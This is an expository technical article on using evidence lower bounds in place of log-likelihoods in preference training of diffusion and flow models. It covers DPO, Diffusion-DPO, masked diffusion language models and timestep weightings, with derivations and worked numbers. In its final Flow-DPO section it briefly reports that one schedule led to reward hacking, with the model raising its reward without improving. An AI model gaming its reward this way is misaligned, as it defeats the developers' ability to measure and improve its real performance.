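# Evidence lower bounds as stand-ins for log-likelihoods in preference training of generative models

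## What preference training needs and diffusion models cannot compute

Preference training adjusts a generative model to produce more of what its judges like and less of what they dislike. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods do this by comparing log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to particular outputs. Diffusion models build an image or a text by removing noise over many steps, and computing those probabilities for them takes too much computation to be practical. Researchers instead use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which they can estimate and which never exceeds the log-likelihood.

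### From preference pairs to likelihood ratios

The data consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt $c$ and two outputs, a winner $x_w$ that a judge marked as better and a loser $x_l$. To learn from such verdicts one needs an assumption about how they arise, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden numerical reward $r(c,x)$ and that the judge prefers the winner with probability

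$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

When two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one output's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

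The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Engineers first fit a reward model to the pairs. They then train the policy $\pi_\theta$, which is the generative model itself, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and the KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another (it is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise). The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is still accurate and stops it from collapsing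 onto a few high-reward answers.

Their contribution was to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The argument starts from the best possible policy, for which there is a formula. With a little rearrangement the objective above becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(c)$, where

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(c,x)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(c) = \sum_x \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(c,x)}{\beta}\Big).$$

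The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is largest when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is $\pi^*$: the reference model, tilted towards high reward. A small $\beta$ makes the tilt steep. The trouble is the normalising constant $Z(c)$, a sum over every output the model could conceivably give, which is too expensive to estimate in practice. But the formula also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

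$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c),$$

and $Z(c)$ depends on the prompt alone. Winner and loser answer the same prompt, so in the difference $r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)$ the two copies of $\beta \log Z(c)$ cancel. What remains contains only ratios of likelihoods. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy in the place of $\pi^*$, insert the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and take the negative logarithm, which yields the DPO loss:

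$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_\theta)\big], \qquad s_\theta = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_w \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l \mid c)}.$$

The quantity $s_\theta$ is the preference score. It is positive when training has raised the winner's probability, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than the loser's. The policy usually equals the reference model at the start of training, so the score is zero for every pair.

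The gradient of the loss shows where the log-likelihoods enter:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-s_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_w \mid c) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_l \mid c)\big)\Big].$$

Each step raises the likelihood of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight $\sigma(-s_\theta)$ that is close to one for pairs the policy still ranks wrongly and shrinks toward zero for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. Any stand-in for the log-likelihood therefore affects training through both its gradient, which sets the direction of the update, and its value, which sets the weight.

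None of this is hard to compute for the models that DPO was designed for. An autoregressive language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the tokens before it. One pass of the network over the finished text gives every factor. The model also samples from the same distribution that it uses to score the text. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) points out that diffusion models lack this convenience, then turns to approximations for ranked lists of images.

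### Online reinforcement learning

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. In online reinforcement learning the policy writes new outputs throughout training, a reward function scores them, and each update moves probability towards the outputs that did well. "Well" is relative here, and the advantage $A(x)$ expresses it: the reward of an output minus a baseline, for instance the mean reward of several outputs for the same prompt. Since generation is slow, trainers often take several updates from one batch, and after the first of these the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. The importance ratio corrects for the change. It divides the output's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that produced it, and the basic objective averages the product of the two quantities:

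$$\rho_\theta(x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(x \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(x \mid c)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\rho_\theta(x)\,A(x)\big].$$

Suppose an output earns a reward of 1 when the batch average is 0.6, and the updates so far have raised its probability from 0.02 to 0.03. Its advantage is 0.4 and its probability ratio is 1.5, so it contributes their product, 0.6, to the training objective. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in reinforcement learning from human feedback, also limits how much an update can gain by moving the ratio away from one. The ratio is the exponential of a difference of two log-likelihoods, so overestimating that difference by 0.5 multiplies the ratio by 1.65. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) write in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that diffusion language models cannot exactly compute the likelihoods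 that reinforcement learning requires.

### Latent variables and the bound

The difficulty comes from the way such models produce an output. A latent-variable model reaches its output $x$ by way of intermediate quantities $z$ that do not appear in the result. (The prompt stays in force throughout, but it is simpler to leave it out of the notation.) The probability of the output is the total over all the routes that could have led to it,

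$$p(x) = \sum_z p(x,z),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when $z$ is continuous. A single term $p(x,z)$ is cheap. The total, called the marginal likelihood, is not, because the number of routes is astronomical or infinite. Sampling routes at random and averaging does not rescue the situation either, since hardly any route drawn at random ends at the particular image or sentence in question.

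The ELBO avoids the total by starting from the output. One chooses a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the routes that might have led to $x$, a distribution that is easy to sample from. The true distribution over those routes is the posterior $p(z \mid x)$, which is as hard to compute as $p(x)$. By the definition of conditional probability, $p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z \mid x)$ for any route $z$. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting $\log q(z \mid x)$, and averaging over $q$ gives

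$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\Big[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\Big]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)}_{\text{gap}}.$$

This identity is exact. The gap is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood. The gap is zero only when the assumed distribution of routes equals the true posterior. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) call this gap the inference error in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*.

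In a variational autoencoder, a trained network supplies $q$, and better training of that network can shrink the gap. Diffusion models take $q$ from a fixed corruption process, so the gap changes only when the generative model changes. If the ELBO of an output rises, the output may have become more probable, or the model's posterior may have moved closer to the corruption process without changing the output's probability. It is impossible to tell which happened from the ELBO alone.

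Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, a study of preference training for an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model, write the substitution in its plainest form. With $\mathcal{B}_\pi(x)$ for the ELBO of output $x$ under model $\pi$, the preference score becomes

$$s_\theta = \beta\big[\mathcal{B}_{\pi_\theta}(x_w) - \mathcal{B}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x_w)\big] - \beta\big[\mathcal{B}_{\pi_\theta}(x_l) - \mathcal{B}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x_l)\big],$$

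and the rest of the DPO loss stays as it was. Each of the four terms lies at or below the log-likelihood it replaces. Two of them enter with a plus sign and two with a minus sign, however, so the score as a whole can come out too high or too low. The word "bound" describes the terms and gives no guarantee about the sum.

The same substitution also works for unpaired data. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the same LLaDA language model and trains it with KTO, which needs only single outputs, each marked as desirable or undesirable. In all these methods, the ELBO is an average over random corruptions, and the available compute allows only a few samples of it during training. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) identifies the resulting noise as a main cause of unstable preference training in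 diffusion language models. This noise is separate from the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, which would remain even with an exact average.

### Three families of model

*Continuous diffusion* is the standard method for images and video. A forward process mixes a clean sample $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, so that at noise level $t$

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon,$$

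where $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows until nothing of the sample is left. A neural network learns to undo the corruption step by step, and generation runs the learned steps from pure noise down to a finished image. The latent variables are the noisy states $x_1, \dots, x_T$, each with as many dimensions as the image, and the forward process plays the part of $q$. Computing the probability of one finished image would mean integrating over every denoising path that ends in it. Lai and colleagues put the length of such a path at roughly a hundred to a thousand steps.

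The bound is far easier to compute. The network usually predicts the noise $\epsilon$ from the corrupted sample, and the denoising error is the squared error of that prediction, $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon\|^2$. For continuous diffusion, the ELBO reduces to a constant minus a weighted sum of denoising errors over the noise levels. Only one choice of weights, the likelihood weighting, gives a true ELBO, and common training objectives use others. In practice, then, the policy is treated as assigning an image a higher probability than the reference model does if it removes noise from that image more accurately. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) and many other works on images adopt this form from Diffusion-DPO, the first method to apply DPO to diffusion models.

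In *flow matching*, a network learns a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed of motion at each point and time. A numerical solver follows this field from a noise sample to a finished output. In a common version, the training path is a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. The motion is deterministic and reversible, so each output has exactly one starting point and, strictly speaking, no sum over routes arises. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, accordingly lists exact likelihood computation among the strengths of flow-based models.

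But the exact formula requires the divergence of the velocity field along the entire path, which Lai and colleagues call computationally intensive. Preference training would have to compute it at every update and differentiate through it. Trainers can instead treat the corrupted samples $x_t$ as latent variables, as in continuous diffusion, and use the squared error of the predicted velocity. When the corruption is Gaussian, predictions of noise, of the clean sample and of velocity convert into one another by linear formulas, so an argument about denoising errors also applies to flow models, with different weights on the errors.

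*Masked diffusion* serves text, where adding Gaussian noise to a word makes no sense. The forward process replaces tokens with a special mask symbol, and the network learns to fill the masks in. Generation begins with a fully masked sequence and reveals tokens over several steps. Kuleshov and colleagues identify the latent variables as the partially masked sequences met on the way, and give the bound as

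$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{U}[0,1]}\,\mathbb{E}_{z_t \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid z_t)\Big].$$

To estimate the ELBO of a masked diffusion model, one draws a masking rate $t$, masks each token with that probability, has the network predict the masked tokens, sums the log-probabilities of the correct ones, and divides by $t$ to compensate for scoring only the masked tokens. By October 2026 such models had grown beyond laboratory scale, and the tutorial lists the open-weight LLaDA family at 8 to 100 billion parameters. It also describes a close relative, uniform-state diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks and has its own ELBO.

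If the model reveals one token at a time, the route from the empty sequence to the finished text is the order in which it fills the positions. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalent description, and *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) derives it from the diffusion loss. The likelihood of a text is its average probability over all orders, while the ELBO is its average *log*-probability. A text of ten tokens has about 3.6 million orders, each of which needs its own passes through the network. For longer texts, the full sum is too large to compute, and allowing several tokens per step adds more routes.

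### A two-token example

With two tokens there are only two orders, and the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Suppose that a masked diffusion model produces a certain two-token text with probability 0.9 if it reveals the left token first and with probability 0.1 if it reveals the right token first, and that it picks the order by a fair coin. Then

$$\log p(x) = \log(0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = \log 0.5 = -0.693,$$

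$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = 0.5 \log 0.9 + 0.5 \log 0.1 = 0.5 \times (-0.105) + 0.5 \times (-2.303) = -1.204,$$

and the gap is $-0.693 - (-1.204) = 0.511$. Read as a probability, an ELBO of −1.204 corresponds to 0.30, although the model produces the text half the time. The poor order does the damage. It hardly matters to the likelihood, which would be 0.45 without it, but its logarithm of −2.303 dominates the average.

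The identity gives the same gap by another path. Whenever this text appears, the left-first order has produced it in nine cases out of ten, since 0.45 of the total 0.5 comes from that order. The true posterior over orders is therefore (0.9, 0.1), while the ELBO assumes (0.5, 0.5), and the divergence between them is

$$0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.511.$$

A second text with probability 0.5 under either order has the same log-likelihood, −0.693, and its ELBO equals that value. The two texts' ELBOs therefore differ by 0.511 even though the texts are equally probable.

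In a coherent probability distribution, the probability of the left token times the probability of the right token given the left equals the probability of the right token times the probability of the left token given the right. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in every pattern of masks with one network, and nothing in the architecture enforces this equality, so the two products can be very different. A perfectly trained network would satisfy the rule and have no gap, which helps explain why Zhu and colleagues consider the bias of the ELBO negligible for a well-trained model in continuous time. Turok and colleagues call the same bound loose. The dispute is over how close real networks come to that ideal, which the two-token example cannot settle.

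If the model always revealed the left token first instead of flipping a coin, the text would have probability 0.9 and a log-likelihood of −0.105. With only one route, the gap would disappear, as *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (2022) observes for deterministic orders in general. Turok and colleagues report that leading masked diffusion models choose positions by deterministic rules, for example by revealing the tokens they are most confident about first. The standard ELBO still assumes random orders. For a model that reveals the left token first, −1.204 bounds the log-likelihood under random-order sampling, which the model does not use. This sampler mismatch adds 0.588 to the distance between the bound and the log-likelihood of the text as the model generates it.

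## Writing the objective for image and video diffusion models

Training an image model on preference pairs requires turning the ELBO into an objective that can be computed from two images and a prompt. Wallace, Dang and colleagues derived such an objective in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced Diffusion-DPO. Their derivation uses exact steps, two bounds, and one approximation with no bound on its error.

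### From images to denoising paths

The probability of a finished image is out of reach, but the probability of a whole denoising path is easy to compute. A path $x_{0:T}$ consists of the image $x_0$ and all the noisy states $x_1,\dots,x_T$ on the way to it, and its probability is a product over the steps:

$$\pi_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c).$$

Each factor is a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network. Wallace and colleagues therefore assign a reward $R(c, x_{0:T})$ to whole paths, and define the reward of an image as the average over the paths by which the policy could have reached it:

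$$r(c,x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0, c)}\big[R(c,x_{0:T})\big].$$

This is a definition, so it introduces no error. If all paths to an image have the same reward, the definition reduces to the image's ordinary reward.

The reinforcement-learning objective also contains a KL penalty between distributions of images, which is as hard to compute as the likelihoods themselves. Wallace and colleagues replace it with the KL divergence between distributions of paths. By the chain rule for KL divergences,

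$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{paths}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{images}} + \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)\big)\Big],$$

and the last term cannot be negative. The new penalty is at least as large as the old one, so the new objective is a lower bound on the old. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InPO*, rely on the same inequality for a pair of states instead of a full path. When the reward depends on the finished image alone, the bound costs nothing at the optimum. The best policy then changes how often each image appears and keeps the reference model's distribution of paths to it, which makes the extra term zero.

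From here the algebra of DPO runs as before, with paths in the place of outputs and an average over paths at the end. With the prompt left out of the notation, the preference score becomes

$$s_{\text{path}} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta(x^w_{1:T} \mid x^w_0)}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w_{0:T})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{0:T})}\Big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta(x^l_{1:T} \mid x^l_0)}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l_{0:T})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{0:T})}\Big].$$

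Given the objective on paths, these manipulations are exact. However, $s_{\text{path}}$ differs from the score in the original DPO loss, because each expectation equals the image's log-likelihood ratio plus a KL divergence between the policy's posterior over paths and the reference model's. That divergence is zero when training starts and can grow afterwards.

### The forward process in place of the posterior

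Evaluating $s_{\text{path}}$ requires samples from $\pi_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)$, the paths by which the model would have arrived at this image. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) calls this sampling intractable, as do nearly all other accounts of the derivation. Wallace and colleagues instead sample from the forward process $q(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)$, which adds Gaussian noise to the image from the dataset.

Replacing the model's true posterior with the forward process is the uncontrolled approximation. It can raise or lower the score by an amount that depends on how far apart the two distributions are, and no inequality limits the change. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024), which adapts the derivation to diffusion models for control, also uses an approximation sign at this step and an inequality later.

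The swap also simplifies the expression. The same distribution $q$ now supplies the paths for the policy and for the reference model, so one can divide both path probabilities by $q$ without changing their ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{0:T})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})}\Big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\Big]}_{\mathcal{B}_{\pi_\theta}(x_0)} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\Big]}_{\mathcal{B}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x_0)}.$$

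Each ELBO contains the term $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]$, the entropy of the forward process, which cancels because it does not depend on the model. The expression inside the sigmoid is exactly a difference of ELBOs. It is the preference score $s_\theta$ from before, with an ELBO in place of each log-likelihood in the DPO loss. *ColorFLUX* (2026), a method for colouring old photographs, describes Diffusion-DPO in this shorter way.

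At the first update, both versions of the score are zero, but their gradients can already differ. In $s_{\text{path}}$, the additional KL divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the update follows the true log-likelihood. In the ELBO version, the gap between the policy's log-likelihood and its ELBO generally has a nonzero gradient, which also affects the update.

### One random timestep per update

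An exact ELBO would require the network to process noisy copies of the image at every step of the path. The path probability is a product, however, so its logarithm is a sum over steps, and a sum over $T$ steps is $T$ times their average. After averaging over $x_{t-1}$, one step contributes

$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{t-1} \mid x_t,x_0)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{t-1} \mid x_t,x_0)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\big).$$

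All of these distributions are Gaussian. With fixed and equal variances, each divergence is proportional to the squared distance between two means, which in turn is proportional to the denoising error. Let

$$d_t(x_0) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2,$$

a number that is negative when the policy removes the noise better than the reference model does. The score is then the average over timesteps and noise of

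$$s_t = -\beta\,T\,\omega_t\,\big(d_t(x_0^w) - d_t(x_0^l)\big),$$

where $\omega_t$ is the factor that the Gaussians supply. Up to this point the rewriting is exact.

The average still sits inside the sigmoid, where one random timestep cannot give an unbiased estimate of the loss. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, and Jensen's inequality for convex functions gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[s_t]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(s_t)\big].$$

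Training minimises the right-hand side. An update now needs only one draw of $t$ and of the noise, but it takes four network evaluations because each of the two images is evaluated under both models. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) presents the steps in this order, with the forward process before Jensen's inequality. Reversing the order gives the same final loss.

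The inequality is tight only if every draw gives the same score, so sampling noise inside the sigmoid raises the loss. The final loss is an upper bound on the loss built from exact ELBOs, but not on the original DPO loss, because the switch to the forward process breaks the chain of inequalities.

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* that earlier work treated the weight in this formula as a constant. In practice, practitioners then combine $\beta$, $T$ and the constant into a single multiplier, and the loss no longer corresponds to the ELBO, even in expectation.

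### A single update in numbers

Suppose the multiplier is 1,000. The training loop draws a pair of images and a timestep, adds noise to both images, and computes the following denoising errors, averaged over the coordinates of each image.

| | Policy | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.1196 | 0.1200 | −0.0004 |
| Loser | 0.1302 | 0.1300 | +0.0002 |

The policy denoises the winner slightly better than the reference model does and the loser slightly worse. The score and the loss are

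$$s = -1000 \times (-0.0004 - 0.0002) = 0.6, \qquad -\log\sigma(0.6) = \log\big(1+e^{-0.6}\big) = 0.437.$$

At the start of training, the loss was $\log 2 = 0.693$. The weight on the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to $\sigma(-0.6) = 0.354$, so this pair now moves the model about 30% less than it would have at first. The reference model's errors affect the update only through this weight.

The changes behind this score are only a third of one percent of the winner's error and about a sixth of one percent of the loser's. Without the large multiplier, they would barely affect the sigmoid's output. The policy and the reference model receive the same corrupted image, so much of the randomness in their errors cancels in the difference. Otherwise, ordinary variation between noise draws could easily exceed a difference of 0.0006. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error,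 so the score would also be 0.6 if the policy had become worse on both images, by 0.0004 on the winner and 0.0010 on the loser.

### The first results

Wallace and colleagues trained two open image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger SDXL, on Pick-a-Pic v2, which contains image pairs judged by users of a web application. Lu and colleagues report in *InPO* that the original set-up dropped about 12% of the pairs because they showed no clear preference. That left 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. Each update used 2,048 pairs.

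Raters compared pairs of images and chose which they preferred overall, which was more attractive, and which matched the prompt better. Overall, they preferred the tuned SDXL to the untuned model in 70.0% of comparisons on prompts from PartiPrompts, a standard test set, and 64.7% on prompts from HPSv2, another benchmark. The tuned model also beat the full SDXL pipeline, which adds a second network to refine the images, in 69% and 64% of comparisons, respectively. These results are from 2023 and the models are now old, but they showed that a loss with an uncontrolled step in its derivation could produce improvements that people notice.

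The trained model can also be used as a judge, because a policy and its reference model together define an implicit reward. The sign of the preference score indicates which of two images that reward ranks higher. On validation pairs from Pick-a-Pic, the implicit reward agreed with the human choice 72.0% of the time for the tuned SDXL and 60.8% for the tuned SD1.5. PickScore, a dedicated scoring model trained on such data, reached 64.2%, and guessing would give 50%. These results show that differences in denoising error carry information about preferences, but they don't show how close those differences are to differences in log-likelihood, because the comparison included no exact log-likelihoods.

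Results from automatic scorers are weaker for the smaller model. Kang and colleagues compared images from the released tuned SD1.5 checkpoint with images from the untuned model on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. The tuned model won 77.8% of comparisons according to PickScore and 56.9% according to CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text. Averaged over five scorers, it won 67.1%. Plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the data without contrasting winners and losers, averaged 76.8%, probably because the dataset's images come largely from models better than SD1.5, so imitation alone helps. For SDXL, whose own outputs are better than the dataset, Lu and colleagues found in *InPO* that supervised fine-tuning made the model worse, while Diffusion-DPO improved it.

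### Which weights give an ELBO

Treating the weight over timesteps as a constant looks like a minor convenience, and for ordinary diffusion training it had long been standard. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, worked out what such choices do to the meaning of the loss. They describe the noise level by the log signal-to-noise ratio $\lambda = \log(\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2)$, which is high for a nearly clean image, zero when signal and noise are equally strong, and low for a nearly destroyed image. In continuous time, every common diffusion loss then has the form

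$$\mathcal{L}_w(x) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\lambda_{\min}}^{\lambda_{\max}} w(\lambda)\;\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_\lambda;\lambda)-\epsilon\|^2\big]\,d\lambda,$$

and the losses differ only in the weighting function $w$. The noise schedule, which assigns a noise level to each timestep, drops out of the integral except for its endpoints.

Uniform weights, $w(\lambda)=1$, known as the likelihood weighting, give the negative ELBO up to a constant. These weights are uniform in $\lambda$, not in the timestep. Drawing timesteps uniformly and summing unweighted noise-prediction errors effectively weights each noise level by $p(\lambda)$, the density with which it is sampled under the schedule. For the widely used cosine schedule, this density is proportional to $\mathrm{sech}(\lambda/2)$, which peaks at $\lambda=0$. Errors at $\lambda=8$, where an image is almost clean, therefore get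 less than 4% of the weight of errors at $\lambda=0$, whereas the ELBO weights them equally.

Weights that never decrease as the noise increases still have an interpretation. The error terms from some noise level upwards make up, apart from a constant, the negative ELBO of an image that already carries that much noise. Take three noise levels with errors $e_1$ (lightest), $e_2$ and $e_3$ (heaviest), and give them the weights 1, 2 and 3. Then

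$$e_1 + 2e_2 + 3e_3 = (e_1+e_2+e_3) + (e_2+e_3) + e_3.$$

The first bracket belongs to the ELBO of the clean image, the second to that of a slightly noisy copy, and the last term to that of a very noisy copy. All three enter with a plus sign, so minimising the sum raises all three bounds. With the weights 1, 3 and 2, the decomposition becomes

$$e_1 + 3e_2 + 2e_3 = (e_1+e_2+e_3) + 2(e_2+e_3) - e_3,$$

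and one of the ELBOs has the wrong sign. Kingma and Gao prove the continuous version with integration by parts. If $w$ is monotonic in this sense, the weighted loss equals an average negative ELBO over noised copies of the data, plus a constant, and the slope of $w$ determines how often each noise level occurs. If $w$ rises and then falls, the loss is still a weighted combination of ELBOs, but some of the weights are negative and the combination is no longer an average. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) gives a slower derivation and extends it to the non-monotonic case.

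Kingma and Gao sort the losses of their time accordingly:

| Training loss | Weight $w(\lambda)$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO | $1$ | ELBO of the image |
| Velocity prediction with the cosine schedule | $e^{-\lambda/2}$ | ELBO of noised copies |
| Flow matching on straight paths | $e^{-\lambda/2}$ | ELBO of noised copies |
| Noise prediction with the cosine schedule | $\mathrm{sech}(\lambda/2)$ | neither |
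| Min-SNR-$\gamma$, a loss that caps the weight of nearly clean images | $\mathrm{sech}(\lambda/2)\cdot\min(1,\gamma e^{-\lambda})$ | neither |

Monotonic weights were at least competitive on image quality. On small ImageNet images, replacing a hump-shaped weight with a monotonic sigmoid-shaped one improved the FID (a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better) from 1.85 to 1.68. The paper also notes that the best-looking samples had come from objectives other than the plain ELBO. An objective can therefore be good for generating images but poor for estimating their likelihood, and preference training inherits both properties.

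The interpretation of the preference score depends on the weights. With likelihood weighting, the expected score is a difference of ELBOs. With monotonic weights, it still compares the two models' likelihood bounds, but on noised copies of the winner and the loser. With hump-shaped weights, it cannot be interpreted as a comparison of likelihood bounds. A constant multiplier on noise-prediction errors under a cosine schedule produces hump-shaped weights.

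In ordinary training, one can emphasise a noise level by multiplying its error or by drawing it more often, and the expected loss is the same. In Diffusion-DPO, the two methods generally differ because the multiplier sits inside the sigmoid, while the drawing frequency acts outside it. They are interchangeable only while the scores are close to zero, where the loss is nearly a straight line. A larger multiplier also makes the sigmoid saturate sooner.

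Kang and colleagues ran into this difference when they split the timesteps into ten intervals and drew 500 validation pairs for each. The size of the implicit reward varied strongly between intervals. It was small in the early denoising steps, where the image is still mostly noise and the model settles its overall layout. Sampling those steps more often did not correct the imbalance enough, so they also raised the multiplier there by a factor $1+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{norm}(1/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}(t)})$, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The multiplier also controls how tightly the loss ties the policy to the reference model, so they avoided very small values at the remaining steps. Their complete method raised the average win rate of Diffusion-DPO over SD1.5 from 69.4% to 78.8% on Pick-a-Pic prompts. It also updates the reference model during training, so the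 new weights account for only part of that gain.

### Velocity errors and Flow-DPO

Most recent video generators use flow matching and predict a velocity instead of noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, adapted Diffusion-DPO to them under the name Flow-DPO. On a straight path with velocity $v$, the noise is $\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)v$. An error in the predicted velocity therefore causes an error $(1-t)$ times as large in the implied noise:

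$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{pred}}\|^2 = (1-t)^2\,\|v-v_{\text{pred}}\|^2.$$

Substituting this into the Diffusion-DPO loss replaces each noise error with a velocity error and the constant $\beta$ with a schedule, $\beta_t = \beta(1-t)^2$, which is $\beta$ for a clean video ($t=0$) and zero for pure noise ($t=1$).

Liu and colleagues report that the schedule derived from the objective led to visual artefacts and to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without getting better. With a constant $\beta$, training was more stable and results improved on all three qualities they measure: visual quality, motion, and agreement with the text. They attribute the derived schedule's failure to the role of $\beta$ in keeping the policy close to the reference model. At $t=0.9$ the schedule reduces $\beta$ to 1% of its full value, so the policy needs a velocity-error margin a hundred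 times as large to reach the same score, and it overfits at high noise levels. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the smaller multiplier also shrinks the gradient at those levels.

Kingma and Gao's classification puts the result in a different light. The derivation of $\beta(1-t)^2$ starts from a loss with constant weights on the noise error, which on a straight path is already a hump-shaped weighting and no ELBO. For a flow model with uniformly drawn $t$, the likelihood weighting of the velocity error works out as proportional to $(1-t)/t$. The three candidates compare as follows:

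| Weight on the velocity error | $t=0.1$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.9$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood weighting, $(1-t)/t$ | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | ELBO of the video |
| Derived schedule, $(1-t)^2$ | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | neither |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | ELBO of noised copies |

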